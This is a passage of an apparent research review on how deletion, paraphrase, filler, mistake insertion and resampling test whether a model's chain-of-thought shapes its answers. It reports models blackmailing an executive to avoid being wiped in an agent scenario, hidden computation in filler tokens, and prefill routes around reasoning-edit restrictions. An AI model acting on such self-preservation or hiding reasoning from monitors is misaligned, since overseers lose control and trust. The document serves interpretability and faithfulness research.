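Even after the researcher has decided what belongs to the reason, many different texts would count as having "the reason removed". Dong discusses a medical version of this problem and credits it to a 2004 paper by Scheines and Peter Spirtes. Total cholesterol consists mainly of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. Counting only these two, a total of 200 could be 150 LDL and 50 HDL, or 120 LDL and 80 HDL, and the risk would differ.

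Dong imagines a trial in which diets keep one group of patients at high total cholesterol and another at medium. The second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. We still can't say what lowering total cholesterol does, because a patient can reach a medium total with various mixtures of LDL and HDL. Randomisation and a larger sample don't help, because the instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" doesn't specify which mixture to produce.

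According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if an intervention were to set X to x, Y would be y" is most naturally read as true only if every such intervention, in the relevant background circumstances, would be followed by Y taking the value y. When Y is random, as a model's recommendation is, the natural counterpart is that every such intervention should make y equally probable.

Suppose the model recommends A in 90% of continuations when the text gives the reason about the team. The researcher tries three texts that don't give it, with these invented results:

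| In place of the reason | Model recommends A | Apparent effect of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10 points |
| "A has a degree in economics." | 70% | 20 points |
| "A has never led a team." | 30% | 60 points |

If X records only whether the reason is present, all three texts set X to 0. The last one also adds a reason against A that contradicts A's CV. So the question of what difference the reason made has no single answer until she says what she is comparing it with. If she compares it with a sentence about A's degree, there is a single answer, at least for those two texts.

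Interventions on the same variable can give different results even when the question is unambiguous. Some epidemiologists call an intervention well-defined only if every way of carrying it out leads to the same outcome. Dong replies that inconsistent results can have two sources, which call for different remedies. The variable may combine things with different effects, as total cholesterol does, or the variable may be fine and some of the interventions may have affected Y by other routes. In the table, deleting the sentence and mentioning the degree could give different results because a degree is itself a consideration, in which case the researcher needs to specify her comparison. The results could also differ because one text is shorter, in which case she needs to control length.

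The researcher might try to remove the ambiguity by holding more of the text fixed. In the cholesterol case, if doctors hold HDL fixed and change total cholesterol, they are changing LDL, and Dong points out that they have replaced the original variable with its components. Similarly, if the researcher compares two sentences that differ only in "led" and "joined", she gets a precise result about those two words in that sentence. To learn about the reason, she still has to try other ways of stating it and of leaving it out.

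### When an average is enough

The alternative to a single comparison is an average over many. If t₁, t₂ and so on are texts without the reason, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = w₁P(Y = 1 | t₁) + w₂P(Y = 1 | t₂) + …

where Y = 1 again means that the model recommends A. With equal weights, the three texts in the table give an average of 60%, and the apparent effect of the reason is 30 points. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 71% and the effect is 19 points. The model's behaviour is the same in both calculations. Only the researcher's choice of weights has changed.

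This kind of average is legitimate. Eberhardt and Scheines allow interventions that impose a probability distribution on a variable instead of fixing its value, and a researcher who draws each replacement at random from a list, with stated probabilities, intervenes on the wording in this way. She can use the average to answer a definite question if she can say why those texts and weights are the relevant ones. For instance, if she wants to know what the model would recommend when it doesn't mention the team, the weights should reflect how often it would write each alternative. If she picked the texts because they came to mind, the average may not apply beyond her list.

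For Dong, some variation within a variable may be acceptable, because broad variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases. Narrowing the range of cases can also reduce the variation. Two ecosystems with the same biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, but biodiversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems with roughly similar interactions. The hiring researcher could likewise restrict her replacements to true, neutral statements about A of about the same length. If the model then recommends A in 68% to 72% of continuations for every replacement, it matters little which one she uses.

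Averages can also hide opposite effects. Dong notes that a cause may help half of a population and harm the other half, so the overall effect is zero. For example, a modest statement of the reason might raise A's chances by 20 points and a boastful one might lower them by 20. In an equal mixture of the two, the reason would appear to make no difference. The researcher should therefore report the result for each version alongside the average.

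## Choosing the edit: what deletion, replacement and paraphrase change besides the reason

Suppose the hiring model writes this reasoning: "Both candidates have a degree in economics. A has led a team of ten, which the post requires. B speaks better French. So A is the stronger choice." To find out whether the reason in the second sentence affects the recommendation, the researcher could edit the text in at least seven ways:

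- Truncating: she cuts everything after "economics".
- Deleting: she removes the sentence about the team and keeps the rest.
- Inserting a mistake: she changes "a team of ten" to "a team of two".
- Negating: she writes "A has never led a team, which the post requires."
- Swapping in another reason: she writes "A has sold software for ten years, which the post requires."
- Paraphrasing: she writes "The job calls for management experience, and A has run a ten-person team."
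- Using filler: she replaces the sentence with a row of dots.

In the table below, position means where the later text ends up, and coherence means how well the edited text fits together and agrees with the prompt.

| Edit | Length | Position | Coherence | Wording | Explicit answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating | Shorter, often by a lot | No later text remains | The argument may stop halfway | No new words | Lost if it came after the cut |
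| Deleting a sentence | Shorter by one sentence | Later text moves up | Later sentences may no longer follow | No new words | Lost if the sentence contained it |
| Inserting a mistake | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | May conflict with the prompt or later steps | A word or number changes | Changes if the altered step states the answer |
| Negating | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Usually contradicts the prompt | A word or two changes | Stays, but may no longer follow |
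| Swapping in another reason | Can match | Can match | Depends on the new reason | Mostly new | Stays if the swap avoids it |
| Paraphrasing | Often changes | Shifts if the length changes | Usually survives | Changes throughout | May change or disappear |
| Using filler | Can match | Can match | Breaks at the filler | Carries no meaning | Lost wherever the filler covers it |

Deletion adds nothing, but here it leaves "B speaks better French. So A is the stronger choice," where the only remaining difference between the candidates favours B. The model might react to the broken argument as much as to the missing reason. Negation keeps most of the words but adds a reason against A. The swap has exactly as many words as the original and supports A in the same way, but it can only compare one reason with another.

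A good paraphrase keeps the reason, so it serves as a check on the other edits.

Some experiments try to change one feature and leave the others alone. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) uses a paraphrasing model instructed to reword the first half of a text and keep the formatting, including the blank spaces, as close to the original as possible. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) includes an edit that puts a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" before a faulty step, which lowers the stated confidence but keeps the claim. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for evaluating reasoning text, includes an edit that reorders the steps with little change in wording, though this may also break the argument.

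### What comes after the edit

The researcher also has to decide what to do with the text that follows her edit. If she negates the sentence about the team and keeps the rest, "So A is the stronger choice" is still there, and the model may choose A because of it. If she discards the rest and lets the model continue, it may generate other reasons, and their effects become part of her result. The translation experiments count removing a faulty step as one intervention and removing it and regenerating the rest as another.

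Besides editing the reasoning, experimenters often add a request for the final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a test that cuts the reasoning at a chosen step and appends text asking for the answer. This request is also a change to the text, so the unedited version needs it too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, object to asking in a separate turn of the conversation, because the model can then work out the answer again from the original question. Instead, they make the model continue directly from the edited step.

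The mode the model runs in can change too. In the translation experiments, the model wrote its reasoning with thinking mode on, and the researchers replayed the edited reasoning with it off. A difference between the original and replayed translations could come from the mode switch. Replaying the unedited reasoning with thinking mode off as well would remove this problem.

### Four tests from 2023

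Many later experiments are variations on the four tests of Lanham and colleagues, who used a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, most three to six sentences long. They then asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

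The truncation test cuts the reasoning after each sentence in turn and checks whether the model still gives the answer it gave with the complete text. The score is the area over the curve that plots the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning provided. An area of 0 means the answer never changed. A larger area means it changed more often, or changed even when the cut came late.

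In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task was to find the share of the population with at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues found that the model often picked the nearest option in such cases.

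| Task | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
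| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point. The mistake areas are larger than the truncation areas for every task. This might be because a mistake adds false information, while truncation only removes information. But the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the truncation curve includes the complete text, where the answers match by definition.

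Truncating the reasoning and adding mistakes to it were both meant to detect post-hoc reasoning. The other two tests were closer to controls for other changes that come with an edit. To test whether length alone raised accuracy, Lanham and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning with groups of dots, up to as many as there were tokens in the longest sample. Accuracy did not improve on any task and fell on some, possibly because long rows of dots are unlike the text the model was trained on. To test whether the exact wording mattered, they had a model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning and let the original model finish it. The paraphrasing model never saw the question, so nothing prompted it to steer the text towards a right answer. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks.

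Their printed example shows how hard it is to paraphrase without changing the content. The original states that being waves is "the only similarity" between light and sound. The paraphrase says that they are similar because both are waves but differ in many fundamental ways, which drops the claim that there is only one similarity. Stable accuracy over thousands of questions doesn't show that each paraphrase kept the reason intact.

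None of the four tests separates explicit answer text from the reasoning before it. Lanham and colleagues explain in a footnote that they didn't paraphrase the complete reasoning because its last steps almost always state the answer, which the model would trivially have repeated. This also makes the truncation results harder to interpret. On AQuA, the answer rarely matched the original until the last two sentences were in place. The model may have needed those sentences to work out the answer, or because they stated it.

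### Removing the answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested what an explicit answer does to such experiments. The main data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, swapping operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". This kept the length and sentence structure almost unchanged. Garcia then gave the question and the corrupted solution to a model and asked for the answer. The same procedure followed on solutions without the answer line. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, were:

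| Corrupted part | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points when the solutions had an answer line and by 4 points when they did not. With the answer line, corrupting the last third also corrupted the number in that line, and the model mostly relied on that number. Someone who tested only solutions with an answer line would wrongly conclude that the essential calculation happens at the end. Without the line, the middle third mattered slightly more than the others.

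Garcia describes the comparison as matched, with 300 problems on each side, but the 76-point drop in the detailed tables is for 100 problems. The difference between 76 and 4 is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion, but the claimed 19-fold reduction is less exact than it looks.

Garcia presents the experiment as a re-analysis of the protocol in Lanham and colleagues, which is only partly fair. Lanham and colleagues did not include GSM8K in their eight tasks, and in their mistake test the model regenerated everything after the mistake, so no original answer line remained to mislead it. Garcia's criticism applies better to their truncation test and to later studies that corrupt a finished text in place.

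#### Correct reasoning with a wrong answer

To separate reasoning from answer text, Garcia combined correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer at these rates, with 300 problems in each cell:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, showed a similar pattern with 150 problems per cell. The figures were 100% and 35% in the top row, and 99% and 5% in the bottom row.

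Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line. That holds in the left column, where corrupting the reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's score by only 5 points, but in the right column the drop was 38 points. When a correct answer is already present, the model can copy it, so corrupting the reasoning has little effect on the score. The effect of the reasoning therefore depends on the answer line, which would appear as an interaction in a factorial analysis. In the hiring case, leaving "So A is the stronger choice" in place could likewise hide the influence of the sentence about the team.

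A larger set of experiments kept the reasoning correct and changed only the answer line. On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and the model gave the planted wrong answer 63% of the time. It could answer only 6% of the problems from the question alone, so it clearly used the solutions. Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer in 200 trials with a more strongly worded wrong line. It often put a minus sign before the planted number, so it followed the wrong line 100% of the time if those answers count as matches, but 30% if only exact matches count.

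To test whether the effect depends on using solutions the model did not write, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own, kept the 147 that were correct, and changed their answer lines. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as with the prepared solutions. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, it followed the wrong line 76% of the time, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

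#### Where the answer stands

The position of the answer text matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time, down from 59%. In another test, the model gave the wrong answer 32% of the time when the last line stated it, but in none of 100 trials when Garcia replaced that line with a sentence that contained no answer.

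Garcia also made 60 artificial problems whose solutions had no answer line and set up the important quantities in the opening steps. Corrupting the first third of these solutions reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%. Corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%, a drop that could be due to chance. The problems differ from GSM8K in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than removing a line from the same solutions, but it shows that the end isn't always the most sensitive part of a solution.

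#### Replacement sentences with effects of their own

Removing an answer line leaves a gap, which the experimenter may want to fill with something neutral. One of Garcia's replacements was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." It made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign before 94 of 100 answers, and the model's accuracy fell to 6%. Corrupting the last third then raised accuracy to 16%. A researcher who hadn't read the answers might have concluded that the errors helped the model reason.

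Using "The calculation above gives the result" instead of the first replacement raised accuracy to 27%, compared with 61% for the original answer line. To remove this difference in starting accuracy, Garcia looked at the 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the line. On these problems, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and by 11 points without it. However, the 76 problems were selected by their results and may be unusual.

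In a separate check on 500 problems, Garcia replaced the answer line with each of three neutral sentences in turn. Accuracy fell from 95% with the original line to 75%, 61% and 70% with the replacements, so the missing answer mattered. The best and worst replacements were 14 points apart, which shows that supposedly neutral sentences can differ a lot in their effect on accuracy.

#### Larger models and the proposed checks

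Larger models follow a wrong answer line less often. On the same version of the test, with 100 problems for each model, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Size explains only part of the difference, because two other models with 14 billion parameters followed it more often. Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time on a different version of the test.

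A model can ignore a wrong answer line and still depend on a correct one. For Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third lowered the score by 17 points with the answer line and 2 points without it. Qwen 2.5-32B solved every problem without the line, and corrupting any third lowered its score by at most 2 points. Garcia concludes that the format no longer determines the result at that size. But the tables compare corruption with and without the line only for smaller models, so the conclusion partly rests on the separate finding that the 32B model ignores wrong answers.

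Garcia proposes three checks for experiments that corrupt reasoning text:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, the reasoning wasn't necessary, and the effects of corrupting it are hard to interpret.
2. Record where the text states the final answer. If this is always the same place, rerun the experiment without the answer statement.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

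The checks are useful and easy to run, but they control for only one of the several changes that can accompany an edit. In the hiring case, they would have revealed the missing conclusion, but not the change of tone or a replacement that introduced another reason.

Garcia is an independent researcher working alone, so it would help if others replicated the results. All the models had published weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The main results concern texts that end with an answer line, and most of the texts were prepared solutions. It is unclear how well the results apply to the long and untidy reasoning of the largest current models.

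### Early mistakes and late mistakes

Jia and Mu found what looks like the opposite pattern. They took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, inserted an error about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, removed everything after it and let the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the continuation ended in a wrong answer 33.5% of the time after an early error, 27.4% after one in the middle and 22.5% after a late one.

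The two results are compatible because the experiments treated the later text differently. Garcia kept it, so an early error could be harmless if the original answer was still there at the end. Jia and Mu removed it, so the model had to write the rest, and an early error could spread through more steps than a late one. Continuations went wrong 19.7% of the time with one or two steps left and 41% of the time with nine or more. The number of remaining steps doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the difficulty of the problems also varied.

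Jia and Mu used seven kinds of error. Two altered a number or an operator. The other five were verbal, such as negating a fact, drawing a false analogy, ruling out the correct option or confidently announcing a wrong one. The last of these states an answer outright, as in their example "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", so it tests whether the model obeys a stated answer as well as whether it relies on the reasoning.

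According to Jia and Mu, task difficulty matters far more than the kind of edit. Gemma's answers went wrong after 3.9% of edits on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the regression explained, and the type of edit accounted for 0.8%.

The regression groups the seven edits into two types, numerical and verbal, so it can hide large differences in particular cases. On multi-step arithmetic, numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and verbal errors 18.6%. On tasks with logical expressions or object counting, numerical errors did slightly less damage than verbal ones. An edit seems to affect the answer more when it changes something the task needs.

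The estimate for the hardest tasks may be too high. Two people labelled a random sample and judged that 24% of continuations followed the error on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B similarly followed errors more often on harder tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained specifically for reasoning, followed errors much less often, and its rate did not rise steadily with difficulty.

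### Length without meaning

If shortening the text can affect the answer, the gap can be filled with meaningless text, provided that this filler doesn't affect the answer either. In 2023 that seemed a fair assumption. The dots used by Lanham and colleagues gave no benefit, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with filler and with an immediate answer. The paper also showed that small models could learn to use dots for certain problems, but only after special training, and warned that larger models might behave differently.

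Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training, contrary to nostalgebraist's account. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and the place for its answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

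The models used the extra positions provided by filler tokens to calculate. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations at those tokens. When they copied the stored filler activations from one problem into another, the probability of the first problem's answer rose sharply. Replacing a deleted reason with dots could therefore help the model reach its answer through a different computation.

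The kind of filler matters too. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences gave scores about ten points lower on one task than dots or ordinary counting, and that filler before the question gave no benefit. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Many improved, by up to 13 points, but the best filler depended on the model and the task. For Qwen3-235B, it also depended on how many worked examples came before the question, and fillers that hurt most with no examples helped most with five or ten.

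Some fillers disrupt the model's behaviour. Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the multiplication problems correctly without filler. With lists of animals, fruits or colours, its accuracy fell almost to zero, partly because it gave long outputs instead of short answers. Baherwani and colleagues point out that adding tokens changes the positions of the later text and the model's attention to it, so they don't credit all the gains to extra computation. In one test, filler helped even when the model could not pass information about the question into it, so no calculation specific to the question could have taken place in the filler.

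In these experiments, filler appears where a model would otherwise answer at once. The hiring researcher would put it among real sentences, where its effect may well be smaller or different. But dots that mean nothing to her could still affect the model. She could check by adding dots to the original reasoning without removing the sentence about the team.

Text can also help a model without being a valid argument, and may help even when it has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mazes, each followed by a record of a search and then the solution. Models trained on search records from unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and sometimes better on new kinds of maze. This is evidence about what models can learn from such text during training, but it doesn't show that an already trained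 model would ignore a false statement in its reasoning.

### Models that let outsiders edit their reasoning

Researchers running these experiments must control the exact text from which the model continues. They can do this with any model whose weights they can download and run, including recent ones such as Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM 5. Brauer and colleagues made Kimi K2.5 answer without visible reasoning by filling in an empty reasoning section before it began. Researchers could insert edited reasoning the same way.

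If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company decides what its customers may see and change. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude's extended thinking mode described a signature on each block of reasoning, which Anthropic's servers use to check that Claude produced the block. An outsider who alters a signed block cannot pass it off as the original. Companies change these rules often, so a researcher should check the current documentation for the exact model she plans to use.

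Where a service allows it, an outsider can get around some of these restrictions by switching the reasoning mode off, supplying the beginning of the visible reply, and editing the reasoning that appears there. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off in their tests and usually put the filler into the model's reply themselves. Results obtained this way apply to the model with its reasoning mode off, and it may depend on written reasons differently when the mode is on.

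If even that isn't possible, the researcher can paste the edited reasoning into her own message and ask for a recommendation. The model then processes the text as user input, so it may defer to the user or check her argument. Either response could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the team.

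## Writing the new text by hand or sampling it from the model

A researcher can write the replacement text herself, borrow a sentence from another transcript, or return to the point of the edit and have the model write something new. Text from the first two sources is often off-policy, so it may not fit the model's habits or the surrounding text. Because fit can vary while the reason stays the same, a poor fit is an additional change that she has to control for.

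Suppose she replaces the sentence about the team with "Prior managerial exposure does not differentiate candidate A." The model normally writes in short, plain sentences, and A's CV is still in the prompt. The model might continue as if the new sentence weren't there. It might write, "Wait, the CV says A led a team of ten," which puts the reason back. Or it might treat the sentence as text it didn't write and become more cautious about everything before it. In the first two cases, the recommendation could stay the same even if team leadership matters a lot. In the third, it could change for reasons unrelated to the team.

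### Correcting an altered step

Reasoning models are good at repairing damaged reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had already solved (600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. For most of their seven kinds of edit, they changed only the last step before the cut, for example by adding a false mathematical fact or substituting a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from each altered text.

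In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. A researcher who recorded only the answers might conclude that a step had no influence, when the model had needed a lot of extra reasoning to replace it.

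When another model paraphrased the reasoning, the continuations were shorter rather than longer, expressed less doubt and were less accurate. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the content had survived, but in their printed example, a tentative remark that there might be a simpler method becomes a firm decision to use one. Changing the style of a text can clearly affect the answer, but we can't infer that style matters more than false facts, because the paraphrases covered all the text before the cut, whereas the other edits changed a single step.

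These problems had correct answers that the model could work out again. A choice between two job candidates may have no such answer, although the model can still check a statement about candidate A's experience against the CV.

### Noticing that the text has changed

Experiments that ask models about their own text only partly show how an edit affects them, because a model can react to an edit without reporting it, or report it without changing its answer.

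*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tested whether four open-weight models could tell when their reasoning had been altered. The researchers altered half of the texts, warned each model that someone might have changed its reasoning, and asked whether this had happened. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own, which suggests that they were responding to general oddities rather than recognising their own writing.

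When the researchers told models that a step had changed and asked which one, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of edit. On a set of exam questions, the models found a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time, but found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. In a separate test of whether models could tell that their reasoning had changed, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. In the hiring case, the model is therefore more likely to notice "A lives near the office" than another professional qualification.

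Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured two reactions separately. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly answers that it didn't write some of the earlier text attributed to it. Resistance means that the continuation moves away from the position the inserted text supports. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee, and for each model kept only those where it chose the same option in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option.

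Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of insertions in its reasoning and resisted 48.6%. In about a quarter of cases, it resisted without detecting the insertion. It never mistook its own unaltered text for an insertion. Detection rose to 95% in a follow-up that gave the model more help, so the 35% rate partly reflects how the researchers asked.

Detection and resistance also had different causes. Having another model reword the inserted text multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5 and about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no measurable effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording had almost no effect on resistance in Opus 4.5 once Wang and colleagues controlled for which option the text supported. Text that argued against the model's usual preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model.

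Matching the model's style may therefore stop it from identifying an edit, but won't necessarily stop it from returning to its usual answer. It could return to that answer without reacting to tampering, because the question is still in the prompt and whatever normally leads the model to prefer tea can do so again. For closed models such as Claude, the researchers also had to put the inserted text in a thinking block at the start of the visible reply instead of in the hidden reasoning.

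Models seldom mention such edits unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and simply had the models continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pointed out the replacement, and they did so rarely.

An edit can affect a model's processing even when the model doesn't comment on it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", while the model was writing. In all 19 models tested, the text after a replacement was less predictable, by the model's own probabilities, than the text of an unedited answer. The models pointed out the substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they mentioned the odd word, they often blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

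Almost any system that predicts text would become less certain after "scarf" appeared in the wrong place, so this isn't evidence that the models identified the edit as tampering. The edit was also much cruder than replacing one good English sentence with another. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive, or fixated on the odd word. But the result shows that a researcher can't rule out a reaction by searching the continuations for complaints.

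### Comparing hand-written, borrowed and resampled sentences

If off-policy text causes these reactions, the model could write the replacement instead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches, mainly in a scenario adapted from earlier research on AI agents. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose Kyle unless he cancels it.

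For their main analysis, Macar and colleagues used four publicly available reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek R1. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning per model that led to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. In a further experiment, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics. The sentences came from four sources:

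- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' reasoning.
- They took some from the same model's reasoning in other runs.
- They had the model write several candidates at the point of insertion, and kept those with the intended meaning.

Only the last source, resampling, reliably gives on-policy text. The model also bases a resampled sentence on the text before it, so the sentence does not lose its grounds, which was Campbell's worry. To judge the immediate effect of each insertion, the researchers compared the 128 characters before it with the 128 characters after it. They also ran the experiment on mathematics problems.

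| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: changed plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: acknowledged | Maths: changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
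| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Most of this difference arose because the model more often acknowledged resampled sentences without changing its plan. It changed its plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often with resampled sentences. The difference in plan changes was larger in a similar scenario about whistleblowing, where the model changed its plan for 87.4% of resampled sentences and 70.5% to 78.5% of off-policy ones.

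Hand-written and resampled insertions differed more in their effects on the final outcome. Macar and colleagues found that off-policy insertions mostly had effects close to zero, while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail. This is compatible with the small difference in changed plans, because 128 characters cover only about 20 words and a changed plan isn't necessarily a better one. In one example, a hand-written question about whether this was the right approach turned the model from a technical solution towards telling others about Kyle's behaviour.

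Sentences that the same model wrote in another run did no better than hand-written ones, so fit with the particular context seems to matter more than the model's general style. An automated agent that could see the probability the model assigned to each candidate sentence also did worse than resampling.

The resampled sentences may also have differed from the hand-written ones in content. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," is an objection to a specific idea in the previous sentence, that Kyle's girlfriend might have his passcode. One of the hand-written sentences, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," could follow almost anything. A specific objection may be more persuasive than a vague one, whether a person or the model wrote it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to write equally specific sentences by hand.

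On mathematics problems the pattern reversed. The model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of hand-written ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. However, the resampled sentences had the highest average on a separate five-point scale of local effect, so the two measures don't fully agree.

One forum report found that resampling steered models towards a desired behaviour less effectively than inserting fixed text at random places. But successful steering doesn't show that the original reason mattered. Inserted text can steer a model by giving it a new reason or telling it what to do, and an edit that can affect the answer in several ways may work better than one that can affect it in only one. A test of whether the original reason mattered needs to exclude those other effects.

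### Measuring importance and resilience

Resampling can also remove a reason. The researcher returns to the start of the sentence about the team, lets the model write a different sentence and continue, and repeats this many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed this method in *Thought Anchors* (2025) on ten difficult mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

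Resampling was meant to improve on stopping the model after each sentence and demanding an answer. If an essential calculation always comes late in the reasoning, answers forced before it will be poor, even if an earlier sentence had already determined that the model would do the calculation. Calculations appeared to be the most important sentences when the model was forced to answer, but sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more under resampling.

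To compare the answers with and without a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. If the hiring model recommends A in 90% of runs with the sentence and 60% without it, the divergence is about 0.31, using natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so by itself it doesn't show whether the sentence made A or B more likely.

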